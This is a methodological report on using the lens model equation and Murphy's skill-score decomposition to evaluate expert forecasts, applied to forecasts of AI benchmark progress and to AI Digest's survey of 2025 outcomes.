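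Hammond's clinicians provide a rough test of this. The four Rorschach factors predicted IQ with an R_e of 0.479, the clinicians' R_s was about 0.85, and their median achievement was 0.47. Even with perfect matching, the linear part of the equation gives only 0.479 × 0.85, or 0.41. The remaining 0.06 must come from the residuals, which requires a C of at least about 0.14. These are medians, so it's possible that no single clinician had all three values. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that the clinicians saw more than the four factors in Hammond's analysis.

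### Running the analysis on one expert

*The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a 1987 study that is a good model for the procedure. Hammond and three colleagues had 21 highway engineers judge the safety of 40 real highways. The researchers measured safety as each highway's accident rate per mile travelled, averaged over seven years. Safety experts had named ten cues as essential, such as lane width. The researchers took eight from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes.

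The analyst starts by choosing the cases, and the commonest mistake is to have too few of them for the number of cues. A regression always finds some pattern in a small sample. If k cues have nothing to do with the outcome, a regression on n cases will still explain k/(n−1) of the variance on average. The square root of that gives a typical R_e for worthless cues:

| Cases | Cues | Typical R_e if the cues are worthless |
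|---|---|---|
| Hammond's 78 patients | 4 | 0.23 |
| 60 past benchmark results | 4 | 0.26 |
| 40 highways | 10 | 0.51 |
| The 7 AI systems with both a compute estimate and a METR horizon | 4 | 0.82 |
| The 5 benchmarks in AI Digest's survey | 4 | 1.00 |

Having too few cases makes the expert look less skilled than she is. Chance patterns raise R_e, so the task looks easier than it is. The expert's judgments don't follow those patterns, so her weights look wrong and G falls. An analyst who didn't know about the problem would wrongly conclude that she was failing to use good information.

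Researchers therefore often keep the number of cues small, but an analyst who leaves out a cue the expert relies on will find its influence in C or mistake it for inconsistency. It is better to settle the list before seeing the results by asking people who know the task which cues they need, as the highway researchers did. Each cue should have the value a forecaster could have known on the day of the forecast. For Cybench in late 2024, that is the 35% that survey respondents saw. The format of the cues also matters. The highway researchers presented the same ten cues as filmstrips, bar graphs and formulas because they expected the format to change how the engineers thought.

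One expert then judges all the cases. If the analyst uses a panel's median forecast instead, the members' errors partly cancel, and the panel's R_s may be higher than any member's. The answers should be in the same units as the outcome, so that the expert doesn't have to convert a hunch about a score into a rating from one to ten. The order of the cases can also distort the results. *Modeling sequential context effects in judgment analysis* reports that experts making medical prognoses drifted towards their previous answers, regardless of the cues. The analyst can't remove this drift, but shuffling the cases differently for each expert keeps it from coinciding with a trend in the cues.

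A cue whose regression weight isn't statistically significant may still have influenced the expert. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, calls it dubious to drop such cues and report that the expert ignored them, because this overlooks the chance of missing a real effect. That chance is large with 40 cases and ten overlapping cues.

The four components are then easy to compute, but G is harder to interpret. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015) point out in *Error Parsing* that G depends on the correlations between cues, sometimes more than on the judge's weights. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9, the outcome depends entirely on one of them, and the forecaster looks only at the other. Her G is 0.9, although she has given all her weight to the wrong cue. With a single cue, G is always 1 or −1. AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so a high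 G is weak evidence that a forecaster knows which of them matter. All four components are correlations, so they can't show when a forecaster's estimates are always ten points too high.

Finally, the analyst should fit both regressions on some of the cases and test how well they predict the rest. If R_e falls from 0.80 to 0.40, about half of the apparent predictability was chance. The equation no longer balances exactly on the held-out cases, because the residuals there can be correlated with the cues. Methodologists often recommend this check, but Dhami and colleagues found it in so few published studies that they had to drop a comparison that depended on it.

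### A worked example

Take a G of 0.81, an R_e of 0.79, an R_s of 0.80 and a C of 0.05. These are the averages that Karelaia and Hogarth calculated from published studies. The linear part is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80, or 0.512. The residual part is 0.05 × 0.613 × 0.600, or 0.018, so r_a is 0.530. (The average achievement in the same studies was 0.55. An average of products generally differs from the product of the averages.)

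The next table shows the effect of raising each component by 0.10, one at a time. It also shows the effect for a forecaster with equal skill but much worse cues, whose R_e is 0.40.

| | r_a when R_e starts at 0.79 | r_a when R_e starts at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.530 | 0.287 |
| G rises by 0.10 | 0.594 | 0.319 |
| R_e rises by 0.10 | 0.590 | 0.350 |
| R_s rises by 0.10 | 0.589 | 0.312 |
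| C rises by 0.10 | 0.567 | 0.342 |

With good cues, improving G, R_e or R_s helps about equally, so a client should choose whichever is easiest to improve, which is often consistency (R_s). The client can replace the expert with a *model of the judge*, a regression of her own judgments on the cues, which applies her weights the same way every time. The model's correlation with the outcomes is G·R_e, here 0.64, which is higher than the expert's 0.53, although the model leaves out whatever she knew that contributed to C.

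When the cues are poor, finding better ones becomes about twice as helpful as correcting the expert's weights, and so does almost any useful knowledge that the recorded cues leave out. The model of the judge scores only 0.32, barely more than the expert herself. For a forecaster in this position, talking to someone who has used an unreleased model may help more than any amount of training in statistics.

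The calculation assumes that a client can change one component without affecting the others. But giving a forecaster ten more cues may raise R_e and also lower G, because more cues are harder to weight properly. If R_e rose from 0.79 to 0.89 and G fell from 0.81 to 0.71, achievement would drop slightly, to 0.52.

### Sampling the real task

The values of all four components depend on the set of cases used to calculate them. An analyst can get a different R_e from the same cues by choosing different cases, and this can make the same expert look better or worse.

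Brunswik thought psychologists applied a double standard by worrying about whether their participants were typical while generalising freely from a few situations invented in the laboratory. He proposed *representative design*, in which researchers sample situations from the environment where people actually make their judgments. Hogarth (2005) summarises this as a demand that participants and situations each represent the populations to which the researcher wants to generalise.

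Brunswik tried this kind of sampling himself in 1944. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her day, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. The 180 situations gave Brunswik some basis for saying how well she judged size in ordinary life. In a 1956 passage that the Brunswik Society (2022) reprints, he adds that such sampling includes the occasional major failures along with the successes.

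Most experimenters preferred to combine every level of each cue with every level of the others. The cues are then uncorrelated, which makes their separate weights much easier to estimate. But this also produces cases that could never occur, such as an AI model that solves research-level mathematics and fails at school arithmetic. Nobody can sensibly predict how such a model will develop. Even Brunswik's followers used this method. Dhami and colleagues examined 74 studies in his tradition, 42 of which used invented cases. At least 33 of those 42 combined the cues in this way, and none of the 33 screened out the unrealistic combinations.

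An analyst who uses real cases must also decide what population they come from, which is difficult. Brunswik admitted that he had never precisely defined the population for the student's objects. For AI benchmarks, a reasonable population might be every benchmark on which a leading laboratory had reported a score by the date of the forecast. The analyst needs to compile that list from documents of the time. A list made from memory in 2026 would favour benchmarks that people still talk about and leave out those that saturated within months or that laboratories quietly stopped reporting. Some of the worst forecasts may have been about the omitted benchmarks.

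### A study of AI forecasters

Suppose an analyst picks six cutoff dates, half a year apart, from January 2023 to July 2025. At each date she draws ten benchmarks at random from her list, which makes 60 cases. For every case she records four cues as they stood on the day:

- the best score so far
- the number of months since the benchmark's release
- the number of laboratories reporting scores on it
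- the largest training-compute estimate for any released model

An expert forecasts the best score six months after the cutoff. The outcome is the actual best score on that date, measured with the same benchmark version, harness and number of attempts. Sixty judgments is manageable, since the judges in Karelaia and Hogarth's review made 88 on average.

When the outcome is the score itself, a forecaster who simply repeats the current scores will have a high achievement, because a benchmark at 80% will nearly always be ahead of one at 10% six months later. The analyst should therefore run the decomposition again on the change in score, subtracting the score at the cutoff from both the outcome and the forecast. R_e, R_s and G will usually differ between the two versions, but C will be identical, because the current score is one of the cues and subtracting it doesn't change the residuals.

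The analyst also has to decide how much to show the expert. A table with four numbers simplifies the analysis, but AI forecasters normally look for their own cues, and a good forecaster may succeed because of where she looks. A folder of announcements, papers and news stories from before the cutoff would be closer to the real task. The analyst could still use the four cues in her regressions and accept that C will reflect the expert's other sources.

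Hindsight is the most serious threat to this design. An expert who follows AI closely already knows how most of these benchmarks turned out, and her memory acts as an omitted cue with almost perfect validity. It raises her achievement and C, and it lowers R_s by pulling her judgments away from what the recorded cues imply. An analyst who overlooked hindsight would mistake its effect for remarkable insight beyond the recorded cues.

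Hiding the names of the benchmarks and models might help, but experts would still recognise some of them. A very hard mathematics benchmark whose record jumps from 2% to about 25% in December 2024 can only be FrontierMath. Hiding the names would also stop an expert from using what she knows about a particular benchmark, such as how keen laboratories are to advertise a high score on it. A milder precaution is to ask her after each forecast whether she recognised the case, then analyse the unrecognised cases separately. If C is much lower for those cases, memory probably explains the difference.

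The 60 cases are also far from independent, because one strong new model can raise the record on all ten benchmarks at once. The formula for overlapping cues also applies to overlapping cases. If the surprises on ten benchmarks at the same date correlate at 0.3, they give as much information about the average pace of progress as 2.7 independent benchmarks, and the whole study is equivalent to about 16 independent cases. The problem is worse for training compute, which has the same value for every benchmark at a given date, so the study contains only six values of it.

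Dependence also affects the check on held-out cases. If the analyst holds out benchmarks at random, the regressions will have been fitted to other benchmarks affected by the same model releases, and their predictions will look more accurate than they are. She should hold out a whole date at a time.

Asking experts about future results would avoid hindsight altogether. An analyst could collect forecasts for 60 benchmarks today and score them in six months, but all 60 would cover the same period, so one unusual model release could determine everyone's scores. Asking about ten new benchmarks every six months would spread the forecasts over several periods. However, the last results would arrive after three years, and the weights the analyst was trying to estimate might have changed by then.

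## What lens-model studies have found about experts

Nobody seems to have published a lens-model study of AI forecasters. But researchers have run lens-model analyses on doctors, loan officers, meteorologists and many students, and several teams have pooled the results. The largest collection is Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis. Their February 2007 working paper covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, where an environment is one judgment task under one set of conditions. The version published in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers. The figures below from their meta-analysis come from the working paper, so the published averages may differ a little.

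The averages in the worked example above, such as an achievement of 0.55, mostly describe students in laboratories. Only 48 of the environments were field studies, and only 27 involved experts. In 186 environments, participants could learn the task over several rounds, and the averages use their last round. Achievement averaged 0.60 in those environments and 0.44 in the 67 without learning trials. The 0.44 is probably the better comparison for an expert who forecasts without practice rounds.

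Karelaia and Hogarth call those 67 environments "stable", meaning that the judges had no learning trials. In this report, "stable" means that the relation between cues and outcome stays the same. A reader who confused the two meanings would wrongly conclude that people judge worse when that relation doesn't change.

Across environments, task predictability had almost no correlation with judges' matching or consistency, so people used noisy cues about as well as informative ones. In field studies alone, however, judges were more consistent when the task was more predictable. Achievement correlated at 0.77 with matching, 0.52 with consistency and 0.40 with predictability.

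### Correcting for measurement error

Other meta-analyses found lower achievement. Kaufmann and Athanasou (2009), in *A meta-analysis of judgment achievement as defined by the lens model equation*, found 0.42 across 43 tasks. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, found 0.39 across 49 tasks, many of which were also in the 2009 analysis. They excluded studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn, because people at work seldom get either. Their result is therefore close to Karelaia and Hogarth's 0.44 for environments without learning trials.

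Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected for measurement error, which makes judges look less accurate than they are. Suppose a doctor's judgments correlate at 0.50 with the true severity of an illness, but the hospital's measure of severity has a reliability of 0.81, meaning that two measurements of the same patients would correlate at 0.81. The doctor's judgments would correlate with the hospital's measure at 0.50 × √0.81, or 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by √0.81, the square root of the reliability, recovers the 0.50.

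With corrections of this kind, average achievement rose from 0.39 to 0.45. Many of the studies didn't report reliabilities, so the team borrowed values from other research or assumed them. They also corrected for unreliability in the judgments themselves, which makes the 0.45 less useful to someone who relies on experts. An expert's inconsistency, unlike errors in measuring the outcome, affects the forecasts her client receives, so it isn't fair to correct for it when estimating how well those forecasts match outcomes.

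### Experts against novices

Karelaia and Hogarth's averages appear to show that experts are worse than novices:

| Judges | Environments | Achievement | Matching | Predictability | Consistency | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Some training | 29 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The experts had harder tasks, though. When Karelaia and Hogarth held predictability and C constant, the difference in matching between experts and novices disappeared, and experts were more consistent. Expertise had no significant effect on achievement with or without these controls.

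Karelaia and Hogarth treat C as a feature of the task, but it can also reflect what an expert knows beyond the recorded cues. With the averages in the table, the residual part of the lens model equation adds about 0.06 to the experts' achievement and 0.01 to the novices'. If the experts' advantage here comes from such knowledge, a comparison that holds C constant understates the value of expertise.

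The number of cues may also explain part of the gap in matching. Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. Every field study had more than three cues, compared with about a quarter of the laboratory studies. Karelaia and Hogarth didn't adjust for the number of cues when they compared experts with novices.

Having many cues did less harm when judges found or worked out the cues themselves. In environments with more than three cues, achievement was 0.62 when judges did this and 0.46 when researchers gave them the values. This is encouraging for AI forecasters, who usually find their own cues. But the two figures come from different tasks, so the difference may have little to do with how the judges got their cues.

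When experts and novices do different tasks, a difference in their achievement may reflect the tasks rather than their expertise. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues collected, business students had an achievement of 0.63 and business experts only 0.36. But one group of students forecast sales, with an achievement of 0.98, while one group of experts forecast the returns on securities, with an achievement of 0.12. Only one study in the collection gave experts and students the same tasks, and it had just two experts and two students.

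Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) made a larger comparison, not covered by these meta-analyses, in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*. They asked 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students in finance courses to make forecasts about 31 companies. For each company, the students divided 100% among six ranges of possible change in share price over one quarter, and did the same for earnings. The researchers scored the forecasts by squared error, from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

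The graduates had taken more finance courses than the undergraduates, more of them had worked in finance, and more of them consulted several sources, but their forecasts were worse. Their median score, where lower is better, was 1.20 on share prices against the undergraduates' 1.15, and 1.25 on earnings against 1.10. Giving all six ranges equal probability would have scored 0.83 on both.

The graduates' forecasts varied more from one company to the next than the undergraduates' did. Yates and colleagues think this was probably because the graduates responded to cues they wrongly believed were predictive, although they may instead have used valid cues badly. The undergraduates knew of fewer cues, so they had fewer to misuse. The study covered a single quarter, in which about 61% of the companies rose by more than 10%, so the scores might have been different in another quarter. The graduates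 were also some way from being experts, but a newcomer to AI forecasting who has just learned the names of twenty benchmarks could easily make the same mistake.

### Practice and feedback

People did improve with practice. In the learning environments that had figures for both the first and last rounds, achievement rose by 0.18 on average from a starting level of 0.41, over about 100 trials. What judges learned from mattered too:

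| Feedback | Achievement in first round | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| The right answers | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| How the judge was using the cues | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| How the cues related to the outcome | 0.23 | 0.29 |

Judges who start lower have more room to improve, so the table doesn't show that giving judges the right answers does harm. After adjusting for starting levels and features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that right answers helped. Telling judges how they were using the cues didn't help either. Task information, which tells judges how the cues relate to the outcome, did help, adding roughly 0.1 to the product of matching and consistency. But Karelaia and Hogarth didn't find the same effect on achievement itself, so the evidence that task information is the best feedback is weaker than the usual summary suggests.

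People probably learn so little from seeing the right answers because even a good rule often fails when the cues are noisy. Someone who changes her rule after every miss will abandon good rules along with bad ones and become less consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier experiments in which seeing the right answers helped people with simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not with complex and uncertain ones.

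Forecasters may learn no more from their accuracy scores than from seeing the outcomes. Yates and colleagues describe a 1972 study by Staël von Holstein in which 72 people, including bankers and stock market experts, forecast share prices for 20 weeks and received their accuracy scores every two weeks. They hardly improved, and only three of them did better than someone who called every range equally likely. Someone who forecasts AI progress and checks her old forecasts against the results may similarly learn that she was wrong without learning which cue led to the error.

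### When a model of the judge does better

In the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, replacing each judge with a model of the judge would have raised average achievement from 0.55 to 0.64. An analyst can build such a model from the cues and the expert's judgments alone, without knowing any outcomes. That makes such models appealing for AI questions that won't resolve for years, although nobody can check their accuracy before then.

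It follows from the lens model equation that the expert beats her model when

$$C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \;>\; G\,R_e\,(1-R_s)$$

The left side is what the model loses by leaving out the judge's extra knowledge, and the right side is what it gains by removing her inconsistency. With Karelaia and Hogarth's overall averages, the judge outperforms the model only if C exceeds 0.35, but C averaged 0.05. With their averages for experts, the threshold is 0.23. The experts' C averaged 0.17, close enough to the threshold that replacing them with models would have gained only about 0.01.

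An expert is also more likely to outperform a model of her judgments when the recorded cues predict the outcome poorly. If R_e is 0.40 and the other averages stay the same, a C of 0.12 is enough for her to outperform the model, which is slightly below the average in studies where judges found their own cues. Many AI forecasters probably have weak recorded cues and relevant unrecorded knowledge, so a model of their judgments might be no more accurate than they are.

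Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, compared judges with their models on 52 tasks, again leaving out studies with feedback. The models' average advantage was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13). They count 42 tasks on which the model did better, but in their task-by-task figures, to two decimal places, the model did better on 35, worse on 11 and equally well on six. The judges beat their models by the most, 0.14 to 0.19, in a study where clinicians and students estimated IQ from the Rorschach test.

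Kaufmann and Wittmann put the models' advantage over the judges at 0.23 after correcting for measurement error on a smaller set of tasks. That figure, from an earlier paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, is probably too high because it appears to compare the models' corrected achievement (0.62) with the judges' uncorrected achievement (0.39). Using the judges' corrected achievement (0.45), the advantage is 0.17.

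It is also unclear whether replacing experts with a model yields a larger gain than replacing novices. The uncorrected analysis gives a gain of 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices, while the corrected one gives 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. All these estimates assume that a model will do as well on new cases as on the ones used to fit it. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only a test on new cases can show how good such a model is.

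### Weather forecasters and psychologists

Differences between fields are much larger than those between experts and novices. Kaufmann and colleagues found the lowest achievement in psychology, at 0.22, and the highest in business, at 0.50. Among experts alone, the contrast between weather forecasting and psychology is starker still:

| Experts | Achievement | Matching | Predictability | Consistency |
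|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters, five tasks | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Psychologists and others predicting violence or detecting lies, four tasks | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Four of the weather tasks come from the 1997 study by Stewart, Roebber and Bosart that gave experts and students the same tasks. Its four forecasters predicted temperature and precipitation on about 150 to 180 days, using 12 to 24 cues. Achievement was 0.96 for both temperature tasks, but 0.74 and 0.71 for the precipitation tasks. Since the same people made all the forecasts, the difference must come mainly from the task. Models of the forecasters were no more accurate than the forecasters themselves on any of the four tasks.

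Even the 0.96 is less impressive than it looks. If the days spanned more than one season, forecasting each day's temperature by repeating the previous day's would also have produced high achievement.

In the fifth task, seven meteorologists looked at radar scans and gave the probability of hail or severe hail. Their achievement was 0.43, about the same as the average judge's in these meta-analyses. How well weather forecasters judge therefore depends on what they forecast, with achievement ranging from 0.43 to 0.96.

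Experts' achievement in the psychology row was certainly poor, but this may be because their cues were weak. The row seems to show that they had excellent cues and hardly knew how to use them, but that reading is unreliable because experts in two of the three violence studies judged only 40 patients from 19 cues. With that many cues and so few cases, even worthless cues would typically produce a predictability of about 0.70. The reported 0.80 may therefore be mostly chance, and chance patterns also lower matching.

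Not all clinical psychologists do badly, either. Kaufmann and colleagues classify some studies of them under medicine. In one, four clinicians rated patients' intelligence, ability to make contact with others and self-control. Their achievement, measured against psychological tests, was between 0.47 and 0.66. In another, 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles how neurotic or psychotic patients were, and their achievement was only 0.16 and 0.19 on two sets of patients.

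### Where AI forecasting fits

None of the studies in these meta-analyses examined forecasts of AI progress, so applying their results to AI forecasting is an inference. How well it holds depends on which of the studied tasks AI forecasting most resembles.

A temperature forecaster gets a new case every day and learns the answer the next day. They can collect more cases in a year than an AI forecaster can in a career, because a strong new model often raises scores on many benchmarks at once, and those scores aren't separate cases. Forecasters predict rain less well than temperature even though they get feedback just as quickly, so fast feedback can't fully explain their success with temperature, which probably also has better cues.

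AI forecasters can find out whether they were right more often than many clinicians can. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that doctors often never learn whether they were right, because patients don't come back or go elsewhere. Benchmark results are usually public, and a forecaster can look them up within months. But the learning studies suggest that she won't learn much from results alone. She would learn more from being told how strongly each cue has predicted progress in the past, though the public record has too little data to estimate this. Meteorologists know how well their cues predict the weather, both from long records and from the physics of the atmosphere.

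The relation between cues and outcome also changes more slowly in meteorology than in AI. A drop in air pressure predicts much the same weather this year as last year, while a given amount of training compute may predict a quite different level of capability after developers find a better training method. Experience can then hurt as well as help, because an expert who applies her old weights with perfect consistency will keep making the same mistake, and so will a model of her judgments.

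These comparisons apply best to forecasts of benchmark scores a few months ahead. An expert who predicts the decade when human-level AI will arrive has no earlier cases of the same kind to learn from, so her task resembles weather forecasting less than any of the clinicians' tasks did.

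## Scoring numerical forecasts

Lens-model studies measure experts by achievement, the correlation between their forecasts and the outcomes. This correlation can be perfect even when every forecast is wrong. Suppose a forecaster is always 20 points too low, predicting 20% on a benchmark where the score reaches 40%, and 60% on one where it reaches 80%. Her achievement is still 1, and it would stay 1 if she halved all her forecasts. EUMeTrain's *Correlation coefficient*, a teaching page for meteorologists, gives the same warning about correlation.

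Weather forecasters distinguish association from accuracy, and a client who plans around an expert's numbers needs accuracy. The World Meteorological Organization's guidance defines association as the strength of the linear relation between forecasts and observations, and accuracy as how closely the forecasts agree with what happened.

### Murphy's decomposition

The usual measure of accuracy for numerical forecasts is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. A *skill score* compares it with the error of some simple baseline:

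$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{forecast}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse. The baseline here forecasts the mean of the outcomes for every case, so its mean squared error is the variance of the outcomes, s_o².

The meteorologist Murphy (1988) showed how this kind of skill depends on correlation. Write f̄ and ō for the mean forecast and mean outcome, s_f and s_o for their standard deviations (dividing by the number of cases), and r for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Multiplying out the squared error gives

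$$\text{MSE} = (\bar f - \bar o)^2 + s_f^2 + s_o^2 - 2\,r\,s_f\,s_o$$

Dividing by s_o², subtracting the result from 1 and completing the square then gives

$$\text{skill} = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar f - \bar o}{s_o}\right)^2$$

The first term is the most skill the forecasts could have, since the other two can only reduce it.

The second term, conditional bias, penalises forecasts that vary too much or too little from case to case. It is zero when s_f/s_o equals r, so a forecaster whose correlation is 0.5 should spread her forecasts half as widely as the outcomes. If she spreads them just as widely, the term subtracts 0.25, which cancels her r² and leaves her with no skill. A forecaster who knows less about how cases differ should keep her forecasts closer to the average.

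The third term, unconditional bias, penalises forecasts that are too high or too low on average. The penalty for a given bias is larger when the outcomes vary less. For forecasts that average 20 points too low, the penalty is 0.25 if the outcomes have a standard deviation of 40 points, and 4 if the standard deviation is 10 points.

Correlation and skill can diverge widely. Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic skill of ENSO predictions from the North American Multimodel Ensemble*, examined eight climate models that predict sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific up to a year ahead. The models' predictions always correlated positively with the observed temperatures, but some models had negative skill when predicting the middle of the year many months in advance. Their predictions got the timing of warm and cold spells roughly right but exaggerated their size. Averaging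 the eight models' predictions removed most of the exaggeration, because their errors partly cancelled. Barnston and colleagues note that a linear adjustment can also remove it. They had 34 years of predictions from which to estimate that adjustment, and nobody has a record that long for AI benchmarks.

### Who answered the AI Digest survey

Murphy's formula is easy to apply to AI Digest's survey about 2025 because respondents gave numbers and the outcomes are now known. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after Binksmith and colleagues filtered the data. They promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks, and they think followers of some well-known AI researchers who shared their forecasts may also have taken part.

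The participants were self-selected, and most were fairly junior. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI and that 80% of those had five years or less, so only about 15% of all participants had more than five years. Half expected AI that outperforms humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. The group included some strong forecasters, but its results can't show how a sample of leading AI scientists would have done.

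The published forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' own medians, so some of their errors cancel out, as they do in the average of the climate models. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a typical respondent is.

| Question | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (normalised score) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
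| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

OSWorld, the one benchmark here not described earlier, consists of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

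Some of the outcomes are less certain than they appear. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live web pages. Epoch AI first gave 66.3% as the OSWorld outcome and later corrected it to 72.6%.

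### The calculation on four benchmarks

The calculation below uses only the four benchmarks scored as percentages, because squared errors in dollars and in percentage points can't be averaged together. The respondents' median forecasts were 88, 62, 60 and 40, and the outcomes were 80.9, 82, 72.6 and 40.7. The errors (forecast minus outcome) were +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points. The table also includes a no-change forecast, which uses the starting scores of 55, 35, 24.5 and 2.

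| | Median forecasts | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with outcomes (r) | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Mean error, in points | −6.6 | −39.9 |
| r² | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cost of conditional bias | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Cost of unconditional bias | 0.15 | 5.67 |
| Skill | +0.46 | −4.95 |

If correlation were the only measure, copying the December 2024 leaderboard would be a better way to forecast than surveying 421 people. The leaderboard had the benchmarks in nearly the right order, but every score on it was far too low by the end of 2025. The third term of Murphy's formula measures this error. The respondents have positive skill because they expected large gains and got the average roughly right.

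In weather forecasting, a prediction of no change is often hard to beat. If forecasts and outcomes have the same mean and spread, Murphy's formula for skill reduces to 2r − 1, where r is their correlation, so a correlation of 0.89 would give no-change forecasts a skill of 0.78. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* cites an old result that a weighted combination of the long-run average and the latest value beats either alone. Neither the average nor the latest value helps much in forecasting a benchmark score that is rising quickly and has no long-run average.

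The skill score of +0.46 also depends on its baseline, which was the mean of the four outcomes (69%). Nobody could have known that mean in December 2024, so the baseline used information the respondents didn't have. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) instead uses a baseline from historical climate records, which a forecaster can look up beforehand. For the AI survey, the obvious baseline available at the time was a forecast of no change, and against it the respondents' skill rises to 0.91. Both scores are correct, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret either one.

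Four cases can illustrate the method but can't establish how well these respondents forecast. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.81 across four cases runs from −0.68 to nearly 1. The cases also aren't independent. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) adds methods of statistical inference for decompositions of this kind, but any method would reveal little with so few cases.

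Small changes to the data can change the skill score a lot. With Epoch AI's first figure for OSWorld, the respondents' skill would have been 0.56. If the organisers had left FrontierMath out of the survey, it would have been −10.5, even though the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) would have risen only from 12.3 to 14.2 points. The other three outcomes all lie between 72% and 82%, so their mean, which serves as the baseline, is close to each of them, and forecasts score badly against it. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) argues, mainly about probability forecasts, that skill scores often mislead and lose information that the original scores contain. Reporting the error in points alongside the skill avoids most of this problem.

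The analysis of changes recommended earlier, which subtracts the starting score from both forecast and outcome, is even less stable. With the original starting scores, the correlation between expected and actual rises is −0.19, which would suggest that respondents could not tell which benchmarks would improve most. With o3's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath as the starting points, the correlation is 0.92. Some respondents answered before the o3 announcement and others after it, so neither starting point is right for all of them.

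### Before and after o3

The survey's FrontierMath forecast appears to be its best, at 40% against an outcome of 40.7%, because two groups' errors happened to offset each other when pooled. The median among people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", which must mean percentage points, because o3's score of 24% had already beaten the earlier median.) The pooled forecast would have been worse if more people had answered in the first three weeks, before the announcement.

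The date of a forecast also affects comparisons between forecasters. The AI Futures Project ran the survey with AI Digest, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the rankings of its own staff. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who forecast before o3. The other 275 had access to later information, which partly explains his lower overall rank.

Respondents who expected human-level AI soon were about as accurate as those who expected it later. On the AI research benchmarks, those who expected it by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059, where higher is better. This difference was small compared with the range of individual scores on the leaderboard, about −6 to 2, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The results are therefore no reason to trust one group's dates for human-level AI over the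 other's.

### Revenue, public concern and risk levels

The largest miss was on revenue. Respondents expected the three companies' annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.625% did. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

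The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probability was 60% for cybersecurity risk and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but Epoch AI counts that rating as raised too. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question has no answer. Scoring probabilities like these requires a different measure, such as the Brier score.

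Even the resolution of the 30% question is open to dispute. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous because the new system tracked these risks differently. Epoch AI's later table lists it as a yes. If the question is treated as ambiguous, only two risk questions count, both of which respondents thought more likely than not.

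About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If their confidence was justified, about 80% of such ranges should contain the outcome over many questions.

| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
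| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

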